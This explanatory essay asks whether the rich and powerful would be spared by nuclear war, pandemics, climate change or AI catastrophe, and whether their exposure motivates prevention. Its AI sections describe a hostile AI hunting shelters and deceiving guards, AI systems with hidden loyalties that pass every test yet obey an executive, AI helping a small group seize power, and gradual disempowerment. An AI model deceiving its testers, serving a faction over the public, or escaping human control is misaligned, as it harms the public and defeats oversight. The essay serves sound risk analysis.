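# Whether the rich and powerful would be spared in a technological catastrophe, and whether their exposure gives grounds for hope

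## The argument and its origins

One reason for optimism about dangerous technology is that a large enough catastrophe would kill the people in charge along with everyone else. Ministers, investors and heads of companies want to live, and most want their children to live. They should therefore try to stop anyone from building something that would kill them, and the rest of humanity would benefit. Much of the argument's appeal is that it assumes little goodness, since even a thoroughly selfish person would have a reason to prevent the disaster.

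In this argument, the elite are the people whose money or office gives them real influence over whether anyone builds a dangerous technology, and under what rules. A rich film star does not belong to the elite unless she spends her fortune on politics, but a little-known official who signs export licences might. A global catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that seriously harms people worldwide. An existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be a global catastrophe but probably not an existential one, since the survivors could rebuild.

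Shared exposure means that decision-makers would suffer the harm along with everyone else. Insulation is anything that lowers or delays the harm to an elite while others still bear it, such as a private water supply or a house in a safer country. Extinction would leave no one insulated, but other existential catastrophes might spare an elite. Under a permanent worldwide dictatorship, for example, the dictator and his friends could live very comfortably even though humanity's prospects would have collapsed.

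### The main statements

An early version of the argument dates from the first years of the hydrogen bomb. In *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, Russell and Einstein (1955) addressed both sides of the Cold War as members of one species. They wrote that everyone was equally in danger and that "if the peril is understood, there is hope that they may collectively avert it". Their hope was already conditional on people understanding the danger and acting together.

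The German sociologist Ulrich Beck (1986), in *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, the opening chapter of *Risk Society*, explained why the powerful would share the danger. He wrote about the by-products of industry, such as radioactivity, toxins in food, and polluted air and water. Industrial societies had mostly fought over who gets the wealth, but Beck thought that by the early 1970s at the latest, West Germany had also begun to fight over who bears the hazards. Hazards spread differently from wealth. Fallout and acid rain cross borders, and people usually cannot see or smell them. Beck argued that such hazards sooner or later reach those who produce or profit from them, which he called the boomerang effect, and that "even the rich and powerful are not safe from them".

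Beck illustrated the argument with farming. Between 1951 and 1983, German farmers raised their use of artificial fertilizer from 143 to 378 kilograms per hectare. Grain yields doubled and potato yields rose by a fifth, but intensive farming also wore down the soil the farms depended on. Hazards can also harm owners financially, whether or not they ever fall ill. Land loses value when someone plans a nuclear or coal-fired power station next to it, and a fishing business fails when the sea is contaminated. The owners keep legal title to property that has lost its value, which Beck called ecological expropriation.

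Beck summarized this as "poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic", meaning that smog, unlike poverty, affects people of every class. In the same chapter, he conceded that risks have long been concentrated among the poor, who do the dangerous jobs and live in cheap housing near factories. People with income, power or education can get some protection by moving, keeping a second house or learning which foods to avoid. But he argued that there are fewer ways to escape as the hazards grow. Shoppers can avoid contaminated liver, for example, but every class gets its water from the same pipes. He added that sellers promote private protection more heavily as it becomes less effective, and that hazards are profitable for those who sell remedies.

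Another of Beck's concessions weakens the hopeful reading more, because it concerns the case in which exposure is complete. He wrote that people who see no escape from a danger eventually no longer want to think about it, and that a society in that condition swings between hysteria and indifference. Leaders' own exposure, which is supposed to make them careful, could therefore lead them to ignore the danger.

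He also mentioned in passing a business that shared the exposure and did not act on it. Beck observed that health resort owners had so far argued against setting smog standards, even though smog is ruinous for their resorts and a legal duty to publish smog levels ought to make them campaign for clean air.

Beck counted nuclear war as the extreme case of the boomerang effect, since it destroys the aggressor too. But he noticed that the effect leaves no trace before the war happens, and afterwards nobody remains to notice it. This matters for any hope drawn from his work, because people learn from damage they can see and survive. A farmer whose soil is failing sees the damage gradually and can change his methods. A catastrophe that comes once and kills everyone gives no such lesson, so the people who might prevent it have to act on a forecast. Beck grew more hopeful about slower dangers. In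 *Risk Society's Cosmopolitan Moment* (2008), he presented climate change as an opportunity to overcome the bounds of national politics, a hope that Egner, in *Enforced Cosmopolitanization and the Staging of Risks*, considers perhaps too idealistic.

Jared Diamond, a geographer at the University of California, Los Angeles, asked instead what happens when the powerful are safe. *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?* (Diamond, 2003) lists ways a society can see a problem and fail to deal with it. Some of these failures are rational for the people who cause them. International logging companies lease a forest, clear it and move to the next country, because they have no stake in what grows there afterwards. Diamond argued that an elite is especially likely to enrich itself at everyone else's expense if it can insulate itself from the consequences. He pointed to rich Americans who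 live in gated compounds and drink bottled water, and to the executives of Enron, the energy company, who looted their own firm after correctly calculating that they would gain hugely and probably get away with it. He thought such failures much less likely where an elite cannot insulate itself, citing the Netherlands, where a burst dike drowns both rich and poor.

Diamond gave the thesis its best-known form in his book *Collapse* (2005). In *Cocooned by privilege but driving on the edge*, a short summary of the book's lessons, Diamond (2005) called an insulated elite "a blueprint for disaster". His historical example was the Maya kings, who lived on taxes and had their food brought to them. He wrote that residents of gated communities in Los Angeles "lack the personal motivation to solve" the problems of the society outside.

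Even if insulated elites do great harm, it does not follow that exposed elites do little. Diamond asserted something close to this, but only as a comparison, saying that failure is "much less likely" when elites are exposed. His own examples include people who share fully in the harm they cause. Poor fishermen dynamite tropical reefs, knowing that they are destroying their future living, because their children need food today. A friend with contacts in Washington told him that after the 2000 elections the country's leaders discussed only problems that could turn into a disaster within 90 days. When Diamond gave his reasons for hope in 2005, he based them on knowledge rather than fear, since modern societies can watch other places fail and study past failures.

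Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, applied the argument to AI in *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* (2013). He credited the basic structure of his "argument for hope" to Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk. Muehlhauser argued that elites will probably take safety measures if visible signs precede human-level AI, and that such signs probably will precede it, because progress in most fields of computing has been fairly smooth. If elites do take those measures, he argued, things will go well. His reasons for expecting elites to respond to visible signs included the effective measures already taken against asteroids, the growing supply of information, and selfishness. He wrote that personal and tribal selfishness align with reducing the risk from AI "in a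 way they may not align on climate change".

Muehlhauser did not endorse the argument, and said that Shulman did not necessarily endorse its details. He had three doubts: elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning, he put the chance that AI arrives without visible signs above 10 percent, and the safety measures would probably be insufficient. About two weeks later, he collected other people's opinions on the question in *Elites and AI* (Muehlhauser, 2013), and his own answer was "probably not".

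Readers who replied to Muehlhauser's first post argued about the sentence on selfishness. One called it obviously false, because whoever slows down personally loses money, pride and the chance of publishing first, while the harm from not slowing down falls on the whole world, exactly as with climate change. Another answered that AI differs from climate change because, if the problem is real at all, "I (or my family/...)" will probably die of it. The first reader disagreed, replying that many people do believe climate change threatens them in that way, that many do not believe it of AI, and that people who gain by playing down a danger tend to do so. The defender could recall hardly anyone, apart from a politician from an island state, who thought climate change might kill them personally, but granted that the politics of AI could go the same way.

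The exchange then turned to whether people change their behaviour when they hear about a threat of death. One participant recalled arguing at MIRI that they often do not. On her way out of that meeting, a colleague asked another how he had reasoned about riding motorcycles. Someone else said that a person can hear that a thing is dangerous without believing it, and can believe it without feeling it in the gut.

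Both sides of the thread had a point. A decision-maker who could die has far more at stake than a rich person in a temperate country facing a warmer climate. But a single laboratory that holds back still gives up a great deal and may reduce the total danger only a little.

The most confident and most recent statement of the argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues for an international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than all of humanity combined. In an online supplement assembled by MIRI, *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) answers that no nation would reject one if its leaders understood the threat. If leaders expect the technology to kill them and their children, "they will sincerely stick to a treaty, and sincerely help enforce it".

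The argument depends on leaders believing in the danger, and Yudkowsky and Soares treat it as an open question whether they will. The danger must also look close to certain. They grant that if AI had a 95 percent chance of bringing its creator great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, some state might be reckless enough to try. They reply that theory and evidence point to something far worse than 5 percent, but this is disputed. Kraus (2025) titled his review of their book *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Their argument doesn't cover a leader who takes the danger seriously but considers it well short of certain. Because fear may never persuade some leaders, they also want monitoring and enforcement, up to military force against a state that presses ahead.

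### The five premises

Taken together these writers supply the parts of a single argument, which needs five premises to reach its conclusion:

1. The catastrophe would reach the elite.
2. The elite believes that it would.
3. Its members judge that they have more to lose from the catastrophe than to gain from the activity that risks it.
4. They can coordinate, so that one member's restraint does not simply hand the prize to another.
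5. What they then do protects everyone.

If the catastrophe would spare the elite, self-interest gives them no reason to prevent it. They are in the position of Diamond's loggers, who can move on when the forest is gone. Even if it would eventually harm them, those who expect to be the last to suffer can rationally put off dealing with it for a long time.

People exposed to a danger will not act on it if they think it is imaginary or far away. One reader of Muehlhauser's post was optimistic because a risk to the whole world should motivate even people who care nothing for the distant future. Another replied that it will not motivate anyone who thinks you can just unplug the machine. Muehlhauser worried that AI might arrive without visible signs, so that people would believe in the danger too late.

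A person can fully believe the warning and still go ahead, without being ignorant or stupid, if the prize looks large enough and the odds look good enough to them. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such a gamble at 95 to 5.

Even if every member of the elite would prefer that nobody took the risk, each may still take it. Diamond describes how a fisherman on an unregulated sea reasons that if he leaves a fish, someone else will catch it, so holding back would not save the fish and would only lose him the catch. The stock collapses and all the fishermen lose, even though they were all exposed to the collapse and may all have known it.

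The fifth premise is the easiest to overlook. Frightened people with money can spend it on public prevention, which lowers the chance of the catastrophe for everyone, or on a private refuge, such as a bunker or a second home abroad, which covers only those who pay for it or hold office. Fear alone does not determine which they choose, and a refuge has the advantage that the buyer need not persuade anyone else. If the refuge works, its owner is insulated and has less at stake in the next decision about the technology. An owner who wrongly thinks it would work remains exposed but no longer believes so. Public prevention can also be sincere but inadequate, as Muehlhauser expected of safety measures for AI.

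An argument that depends on several premises is weaker than any one of them. If, for illustration, each of the five premises had an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, all five would hold together about 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵). At 90 percent each, the figure is 59 percent. A person can therefore find every step plausible and still have no good reason to be confident in the conclusion.

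The premises about belief and judgement need not hold for every member of the elite, only for a group strong enough to restrain the others. The enforcement Yudkowsky and Soares propose is meant to provide that restraint, since a coalition of frightened great powers could deter a leader who is not frightened. How large the group must be depends on the technology. If building it takes a vast and visible factory, a few governments can keep watch, but if a small team can build it unnoticed, a single unpersuaded member may be enough to undo the others' restraint.

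### Some motive and enough motive

People who use the argument tend to conflate two claims. The weaker claim is that shared exposure gives an elite some motive for care that it would otherwise lack. The stronger claim is that this motive is enough to prevent the catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares write of rogue nations, "They don't want to die either." This is true of nearly everyone, but it establishes only the weaker claim. For example, a motorcyclist's wish to stay alive may lead him to buy a good helmet but not to give up riding.

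The modest claim needs little beyond exposure, belief and an ordinary wish to live, while the ambitious claim needs all five premises. Refuting the modest claim would require evidence that exposed elites behave no more carefully than insulated ones in similar circumstances. A single elite that knew it was exposed and brought the disaster on itself anyway would refute the ambitious claim as a general rule, but wouldn't show how often the rule fails. A story about leaders who did take care, such as Diamond's about the Dutch, supports the modest claim. It supports the ambitious one much less than it seems to, because the danger may have been unusually visible or the remedy unusually easy.

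The two claims also lead to opposite advice. Muehlhauser had asked whether elites would manage AI well without special efforts by outsiders. One optimistic reader concluded that if people will by default do about as well as anyone could hope, outsiders can do little to reduce the risk further. Under the modest claim, outsiders can do a good deal. They can make the danger plain to the people it would kill, help rivals make agreements that each can check, and oppose arrangements that let decision-makers escape the results of their decisions.

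## Which catastrophes would reach the rich and powerful

A catastrophe can reach the rich and powerful by killing them or by destroying the source of their wealth or power. A billionaire who survives a nuclear war in a shelter may own shares in companies that no longer exist, and a minister who survives the collapse of the state loses both the office and its bodyguards. Whether a catastrophe reaches the elite also depends on the hazard and on how long their protection has to last, since ten years of failed harvests would require a very different shelter from three weeks of riots.

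### Private refuges

The best-known account of refuges for the rich is *Doomsday Prep for the Super-Rich* (2017) by Evan Osnos, a journalist at the New Yorker. Osnos visited the Survival Condo Project in Kansas, which SFist (2017), a San Francisco news site, described as a fifteen-storey luxury apartment complex inside an underground missile silo. The head of an investment firm told him that he kept a helicopter fuelled at all times and had a bunker with an air-filtration system. IMD's *What tech’s survivalist billionaires should be doing instead* later quoted the remark. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn, estimated that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had some kind of insurance against the apocalypse. The Brazilian business magazine Exame repeated this estimate in September 2026 in *Como os bilionários da tecnologia estão se preparando para o fim*. But the estimate is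 only Hoffman's impression from 2017, though he is well connected, and it counts anyone with a discreet house abroad.

Companies now sell shelters ready-made. Exame listed an entry-level bunker from the Czech firm Oppidum at 7.5 million euros and a top model at 40 million dollars, with its own power supply and an armoured vault for art. The American company Vivos runs a site in South Dakota with 575 units, each for 10 to 24 people. Another American firm, SAFE, has announced a 300-million-dollar underground club for 625 members. Nobody has tried any of these shelters in the kind of disaster they are meant for. Buying one is weak evidence that the buyer thinks a disaster is likely, since 40 million dollars is 4 percent of a one-billion-dollar fortune and a much smaller share of the largest fortunes.

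Some of the buyers run AI companies. Harrison Dupré (2025) collected reports about them in *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society*. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has been building an underground space of roughly 5,000 square feet, which he calls a "little shelter", at his compound in Hawaii. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2016 that he had guns, gold, potassium iodide, antibiotics, gas masks and land in Big Sur he could fly to. According to the journalist Karen Hao, OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever once told colleagues that they would build a bunker before releasing AGI, AI that is generally more intelligent than people. Harrison Dupré links these preparations to fear of AI, but most of Altman's list suits older dangers. Potassium iodide protects the thyroid from radioactive fallout, and antibiotics treat infections.

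Most of these plans depend on employees. A former private equity partner told Naked Capitalism (2017), a finance blog, that wealthy people planning an escape worried that the pilot of their private jet might fly out his own family and leave them stranded, so they promised his relatives seats on the plane.

The same worry dominated a meeting between a group of billionaires and Douglas Rushkoff, a media theorist who wrote *Survival of the Richest* (2022). As Rushkoff recounts in *Step this way and escape the apocalypse*, the men knew they would need armed guards against raiders and angry mobs, and one had already arranged for a dozen Navy SEALs to come to his compound when he signaled. They could not work out how to pay guards once money was worthless, or how to stop the guards from choosing their own leader. They considered securing the food with combination locks that only they could open,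 making the guards wear disciplinary collars, and replacing them with robots if these could be built in time. Rushkoff told them that treating the guards as friends now was the best way to have their loyalty later.

Rushkoff does not name the men, so nobody can check the story, but the difficulty of keeping guards loyal is real. A guard obeys his employer because he wants his wages and because the police would arrest him if he robbed the house. Both reasons depend on a working society outside the walls. A refuge is therefore most dependable in a short emergency, when the guards expect the banks and the courts to reopen.

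### Nuclear war

Nuclear explosions would kill people in and around the targets, but governments keep bunkers for their leaders, and a rich person with enough warning could be far away. The larger danger to people elsewhere is famine. Soot from burning cities could rise too high for rain to wash it out, blocking sunlight for years and ruining harvests around the world. Scientists call the most severe form of this a nuclear winter.

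Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and her colleagues modelled six possible nuclear wars in *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production due to climate disruption from nuclear war soot injection* (2022). The wars ranged from a small exchange between India and Pakistan to a full war between the United States and Russia. For each one, they estimated how the soot would change the climate, how that would affect crops and fisheries, and how many calories would be available in each country. They assumed that international food trade would stop as each country fed its own people first, and they tested different assumptions about livestock, such as people eating the grain that now goes to animals.

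Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* reports that the smallest war modelled, producing 5 million tonnes of soot, would cut world calorie production by 7 percent over the first five years. A war producing 47 million tonnes would cut it by up to 50 percent, and a war between the United States and Russia, producing 150 million tonnes, would cut it by 90 percent within three to four years. Cosmos' *A nuclear war could starve five billion people* reports that the war between the United States and Russia would kill about 360 million people at first, and that a further five billion could starve within two years. A war between India and Pakistan could starve between 255 million and 2.5 billion people.

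The famine would be very uneven. Countries at middle and high latitudes would suffer most, because their growing seasons are already short and temperatures there would fall further. Britain would lose a larger share of its food than India. France would do fairly well in the smaller wars, since it could eat what it now exports. Australia could feed itself even after the largest war, mainly on wheat, which would grow relatively well in the cooler weather.

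If the smallest war left the world with 7 percent less food, prices would rise and the poor would go without, but a rich person outside the war zone would probably suffer little beyond the higher prices. In the largest war, even the rich would find almost nothing to buy in New York or Moscow. They would need a place in the Southern Hemisphere, and they would have to get there while planes still flew. This would be much harder for people in office than for people with fortunes, because all nine nuclear-armed states lie in the Northern Hemisphere and a president who left for New Zealand during a crisis would in effect be resigning.

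Scientists disagree about how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere, and so about how bad the famine would be. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of possible causes, presents the findings of Xia and her colleagues alongside those of Reisner and colleagues, who predict less soot and milder effects. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress requested, found that the greatest uncertainties were about the fires and their smoke, and about how ecosystems and people would respond. Ross notes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025) that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly found severe effects, while scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have mostly doubted them. He thinks the laboratories' interests have shaped their judgement, though he grants that many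 of the uncertainties are real. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027. If the milder estimates are right, a rich person far from the targets has a much better chance of surviving, and a government that starts a war has less to fear from the smoke its own weapons cause.

A refuge needs more than food, even where crops survive. Matt Boyd, an independent researcher, and Nick Wilson, a professor at the University of Otago, studied which islands could sustain an industrial society after a nuclear war. They applied published crop models to 38 island nations and found that only Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu could probably feed their people through an extreme nuclear winter (University of Otago, 2023). But Boyd and Wilson (2022) warned in *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sun-reducing catastrophes* that New Zealand, the country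 they examined most closely, could still face rapid societal breakdown if trade stopped.

Their reasons mostly concern New Zealand's dependence on other countries. It imports all its refined fuel and has closed its only refinery. It uses over 3.7 billion litres of diesel a year and holds about 21 days' supply onshore, according to Adapt Research, Boyd's research firm. Trucks carry almost all the country's food, and only 1.2 percent of the country's vehicles were electric when Boyd and Wilson wrote a commentary on their study. New Zealand makes few of the spare parts that its tractors and dairies need, and often flies in foreign experts to repair essential machinery. Some of its major banks keep important data overseas. Boyd and Wilson thought that such a country could return to farming without industry, roughly as in the eighteenth century. They were answering the philosopher Toby Ord, who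 had found it hard to see why New Zealand would not survive with most of its technology and institutions intact.

New Zealand experienced a mild form of this in 2026, when a crisis in the Strait of Hormuz threatened its fuel supply. In Scoop's *Hormuz Crisis Is A Symptom, Not Story*, Boyd said that the foreign ministry had modelled exactly that scenario in July 2025, but that the government still had no framework for the decisions it now faced. Boyd campaigns for more planning of this kind, so he is not a neutral judge of the response.

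The owner of a shelter in New Zealand would have enough stored food for the first year or two of a cold period that could last a decade or more. After that he would depend on local farmers having diesel and being willing to supply him. He would also have to do without any medicine that can't be made in the country.

### Pandemics and climate change

An engineered pandemic is an outbreak of a disease that someone has deliberately made more contagious or more deadly. Distance helps protect people from it. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 152 documents on which places could best withstand global catastrophes. During COVID-19, islands had 64.8 excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal times) per 100,000 people, while other places had 194.3. In 2020 and 2021, places that tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it had 2.1 fewer deaths per 100,000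 people than expected, while places that tried neither had 166.5 more than expected.

*Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* combines 14 global indices to score islands from 0 to 1 as refuges from an extreme pandemic. Australia scores 0.71, New Zealand 0.64 and Iceland 0.58. These scores measure how well a country might preserve its people and technology, so they are little guide to the safety of a private compound. The islands that did well protected everyone on them through border controls that only a state can enforce. A foreigner who arrives after the border has closed may not get in, so citizenship could be more useful than a bunker. PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel became a New Zealand citizen in 2011, according to Exame, but in 2022 the local authorities refused him permission to build a partly buried lodge there.

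In a pandemic, a rich household can shut its gates and live on its stores until someone develops a vaccine, which it might then get early. This works for some months if nobody inside is already infected and nobody has to go out. Someone who wanted to defeat such precautions could choose a disease that spreads for a long time before symptoms appear. If it were deadly enough that people stopped going to work, the power grid and the supply of medicines could fail too, and a household cannot stock everything a hospital provides. People in office are more exposed than people who are only rich, because governing usually means meeting others. In 2020, COVID-19 put the British prime minister in intensive care and the American president in hospital.

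Money protects people best against severe climate change, because the damage comes slowly and unevenly. The rich can move, cool their houses, rebuild after storms and pay more for food. Philip Alston, then the United Nations' expert on extreme poverty, warned in *Climate Change and Poverty* (2019) of a "climate apartheid" in which the wealthy pay to escape heat and hunger. He noted that when Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, poor residents were stranded without electricity, while sandbags and a private generator kept Goldman Sachs's headquarters dry and lit. Jehn and colleagues place the greatest exposure to extreme heat in the tropics, the Gulf and sub-Saharan Africa, far from most large fortunes.

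Such protection could last for decades, long enough to cover the rest of a sixty-year-old investor's life. But it depends on insurers that pay claims, markets that sell food and states that keep order. Climate change severe enough to cause wars between large countries or halt trade would threaten him in much the same way as a nuclear winter. His grandchildren would be more likely to face that than he would, though his coastal land might lose its value long before then.

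### The class criticism of Beck

Sandbags around a bank fit poorly with Beck's claim that smog is democratic, and sociologists have made the same objection to his whole theory. Gabe Mythen's *From 'Goods' to 'Bads'?* (2005) argues that hazards still largely follow long-standing divisions between rich and poor. Dean Curran's *Risk Society and the Distribution of Bads* (2013) goes further, arguing that class becomes more important as hazards multiply, because relative wealth determines who can avoid them. In Curran's view, Beck overlooked this because he treated risk as a single undivided catastrophe, when most damage comes in degrees.

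Air pollution reaches almost everyone, but poorer people often breathe more of it. Rentschler and Leonova (2023), in *Global air pollution exposure and poverty*, found that 7.3 billion people, well over nine-tenths of humanity, live with more fine-particle pollution than the World Health Organization considers safe. This broadly supports Beck's claim that smog is democratic. But pollution levels vary a great deal, and they are especially high in lower-middle-income countries, where industry tends to be dirtier. Of the people breathing unsafe air, 716 million live on less than 1.90 dollars a day and have little money for treatment or a move. Within the United States, Jbaily and colleagues (2022), in *Air pollution exposure disparities across US population and income groups*, found that average levels were consistently higher in low-income areas than in high-income ones from 2004 to 2016.

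Beck had already argued in 1986 that private escape routes shrink as hazards grow. His 2013 reply to Curran argued that class is "too soft a category" for how explosive inequality had become. He and Curran disagree less than it seems if each is describing a different size of hazard. Money makes a small difference to health when a hazard is mild, as in a slightly polluted city, and can decide who lives when it is severe but patchy, as in a famine that spares Australia. It makes no difference when the hazard kills everyone. The advantage of being rich therefore rises with the severity of the hazard over a wide range before it falls to nothing, and an elite that judges by ordinary disasters will have learned that money helps.

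### Loss of control of AI

In a loss of control, AI systems act against human interests and no human can stop them. A bunker would give very little protection against a hostile system far more capable than people. Unlike soot or a virus, such a system could search for people and adapt to their defences. It could find a shelter from building permits, satellite images or the records of the company that dug it. It could cut off supplies, jam communications, or bribe or deceive the guards, who may already doubt their employer. It could also wait the occupants out, or break in if it controlled factories and weapons.

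People in a fallout shelter can wait for the radiation to fade, and people in quarantine can hope for a vaccine, but a hostile AI system would still be there when the food ran out, probably stronger than before. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to kill people mainly as a side effect of taking the planet's resources for its own purposes, and a shelter cannot keep its occupants alive if the surface can no longer support life. On this account, a billionaire would be about as exposed as anyone else.

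The argument depends on the gap in ability being very large. A less capable system could do enormous harm, for instance by releasing a pathogen or attacking electricity grids across several countries, and then fail or be shut down. The survivors would then be much the same people who would survive a pandemic or a blackout from another cause, and a remote house with its own power supply would help. Jehn and colleagues note that Ukraine could run its grid by hand after Russian cyberattacks disabled the digital controls, which is easier with older equipment. An AI disaster could thus kill many people and spare some, and the rich would be more likely than average to survive.

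Leaders who fear AI may therefore fear different things. A leader who expects a superintelligence to escape all control has no private refuge from it, while one who expects an AI-assisted epidemic may reasonably think that an island and a good doctor would protect him. Nobody has observed either event, so choosing between these forecasts depends on arguments about how capable AI systems will become and how quickly.

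### AI that obeys a few people

AI could also do great harm to the public while working exactly as its owners wished. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), examines how a small group could use AI to seize a country. Until now, anyone seizing a country has needed many helpers, including soldiers to follow orders, officials to run the ministries and engineers to keep the electricity on. Coups have failed when enough of them refused. If AI systems could fight, administer and plan as well as people, a small group could take over without relying on helpers who might refuse.

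Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar described three ways in which this could come about:

- A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally and would not refuse an illegal order. A head of state could do this openly, on the grounds of efficiency.
- Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI systems that others then adopt. If an army bought such systems, they might pass every test and still take orders from a company executive when it mattered.
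- A few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves. Senior people at a leading developer, or officials who had taken charge of it, could put it to work on strategy, weapons and cyberattacks while rivals had nothing comparable.

Rushkoff's billionaires wanted robots for the same reason. They worried that human guards might stop obeying them, which the AI systems in these scenarios would not do. An obedient machine army would remove that risk, but it would also make a bunker largely unnecessary, because whoever owned the army could rule the country instead of hiding.

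This reverses the first premise for the people in charge. The public could permanently lose its political rights, and perhaps its livelihood, while the rulers gained more power and security than any past dictator had. The rulers' wish to live and prosper gives them no reason to prevent such an outcome and some reason to bring it about.

The reversal applies only to the winners, who might be very few. Most of today's elite would be on the losing side of a successful coup, including rival business owners, generals, judges and ministers from rival factions. A new ruler who no longer needed their skills or consent could take their property or their lives. The rich and powerful cannot know in advance which side they will be on, so many of them have a selfish reason to support safeguards. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar proposed several, such as rules against using AI for a coup, checks for secret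 loyalties, and sharing the strongest capabilities among more people. But an insider who expects to win has a reason to oppose these safeguards, and may be the person best placed to block them.

Even the winners would run some risk. They would rely completely on systems that few people understand, and if those systems stopped obeying, the new rulers would have no loyal humans to fall back on. One of their own engineers might have built a hidden loyalty into the systems. Another country could also have an AI-run army. All of this is a forecast based on scenarios and the history of ordinary coups, and it assumes AI that can replace people in jobs it does not yet do. But it is enough to show that an elite may be fully exposed to one danger from AI and stand to gain from another.

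The table compares the five hazards.

| Hazard | What money or office can buy | How long it could last | What it depends on | Danger that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Early escape, a shelter, a home in the Southern Hemisphere | A year or two on stored food; longer where farms still produce | Warning, loyal guards, local farmers, fuel, spare parts and medicine | Attack, a decade of poor harvests, the end of trade |
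| Engineered pandemic | Isolation, citizenship of an island state, early treatment | Months, until there is a vaccine or supplies run out | Closed borders, healthy staff, power, deliveries | One infected arrival; failure of hospitals and supply chains |
| Severe climate change | Relocation, cooling, rebuilding, expensive food | Decades, perhaps the rest of an older person's life | Working markets, insurers and governments | War, falling property values, harm to descendants |
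| Loss of control of AI | Almost nothing against a far more capable system; a remote refuge against a weaker one | No safe period in the worst case; months in a limited disaster | Limits on what the system can do | Death, with no later time when it is safe to come out |
| Seizure of power through AI | A place in the ruling group | Possibly a lifetime or longer | AI that keeps obeying, and the favour of the other rulers | A purge, a hidden loyalty, loss of control, a foreign rival |

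### Gradual loss of human influence

AI could also take power away from people without an attack or a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they cannot run without them. Companies need workers and customers. A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars, and this gives it a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. If AI can do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, that reason weakens.

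Nobody has to intend the result. A company that insists on human managers falls behind one that lets AI decide, and a government that keeps its human analysts may seem slow beside a rival that has replaced them. Each step looks sensible to those taking it. The changes also reinforce one another, because companies that no longer depend on human labour can lobby for laws that favour them, and those laws can speed up the replacement. Kulveit and colleagues thought people could permanently lose the ability to steer their own societies, and that this would be an existential catastrophe even if no AI system ever openly turned against them.

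Owners of capital would do very well at first. As AI replaced workers, income that now goes to wages would go to whoever owned the machines, so shareholders could grow richer every year while most people lost their bargaining power. But ownership is a legal claim, and it has value only because courts, registries and police uphold it. If AI systems ran those institutions and also made most company decisions, shareholders would own businesses they did not understand. They could approve whatever the systems proposed, or refuse and fall behind competitors. Over time, wealth would tend to move to the owners who interfered least.

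An owner whose AI does what he wants, however, could tell it to protect his control and explain its decisions to him. If that worked, he would be spared, much like the rulers after a coup. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that it would be enough for AI to serve individual people well, because those who gave up profit to keep control would still lose out to competitors. A very small number of owners with no competitors could escape that pressure. For the rest, the danger would arrive late and with little warning, since their incomes could keep rising for most of the time they were losing control.

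## How insulated elites respond to danger

*Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972) calls spending that makes a loss less likely self-protection, and spending that makes the loss smaller self-insurance. Giving up smoking in bed is self-protection against a house fire, while installing sprinklers is self-insurance. A private refuge is also self-insurance. Public prevention is an unusual form of self-protection, because one person's spending lowers the probability for everybody. *National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) applies the distinction to countries, which can stockpile supplies for a crisis or use diplomacy to make one less likely.

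### Buying a refuge or preventing the disaster

Suppose a catastrophe has probability p and would cause a person a loss of L. If she cares only about the average result, she will try to minimize p × L plus her own spending. Lowering p by one percentage point is then worth 1 percent of L to her. Anything that reduces L therefore reduces the amount she would pay to lower p.

Suppose the catastrophe has a 10 percent chance of happening in the next twenty years, and that for one rich woman it would be as bad as losing 500 million dollars, counting her life as well as her property. A refuge costing 10 million dollars would cut her loss by 60 percent, to 200 million. On average, it would save her 30 million (10 percent of 300 million), or 3 dollars for every dollar spent.

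If she has no special influence, a 10-million-dollar gift to public prevention might lower the chance of disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. That reduction is worth half a million dollars to her, or 5 cents for every dollar spent, and only 2 cents once she owns the refuge. The refuge weakens her motive to give, but a selfish person would refuse even without it, because nearly all the benefit goes to other people.

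The refuge matters much more if she belongs to the elite. Suppose she controls a company that is building the dangerous technology, and 10 million dollars of safety work there would lower the chance of disaster from 10 percent to 7 percent. Her four options, in millions of dollars, are:

| What she pays for | Chance of disaster | Loss if it happens | Average loss | Spending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
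| Nothing | 10% | 500 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Prevention only | 7% | 500 | 35 | 10 | 45 |
| Refuge only | 10% | 200 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Both | 7% | 200 | 14 | 20 | 34 |

Suppose a rich woman's expected costs from a catastrophe are $50 million, or $45 million if she pays for safety work, including the price of that work. If nobody sold refuges, she would pay for it. Once she can buy a refuge, she buys that instead, because the safety work would then cost her $10 million and save her only $6 million. This leaves her $4 million better off than if she had paid for the safety work alone. If the catastrophe would do a trillion dollars of harm to everyone else, her choice costs them an average of $30 billion.

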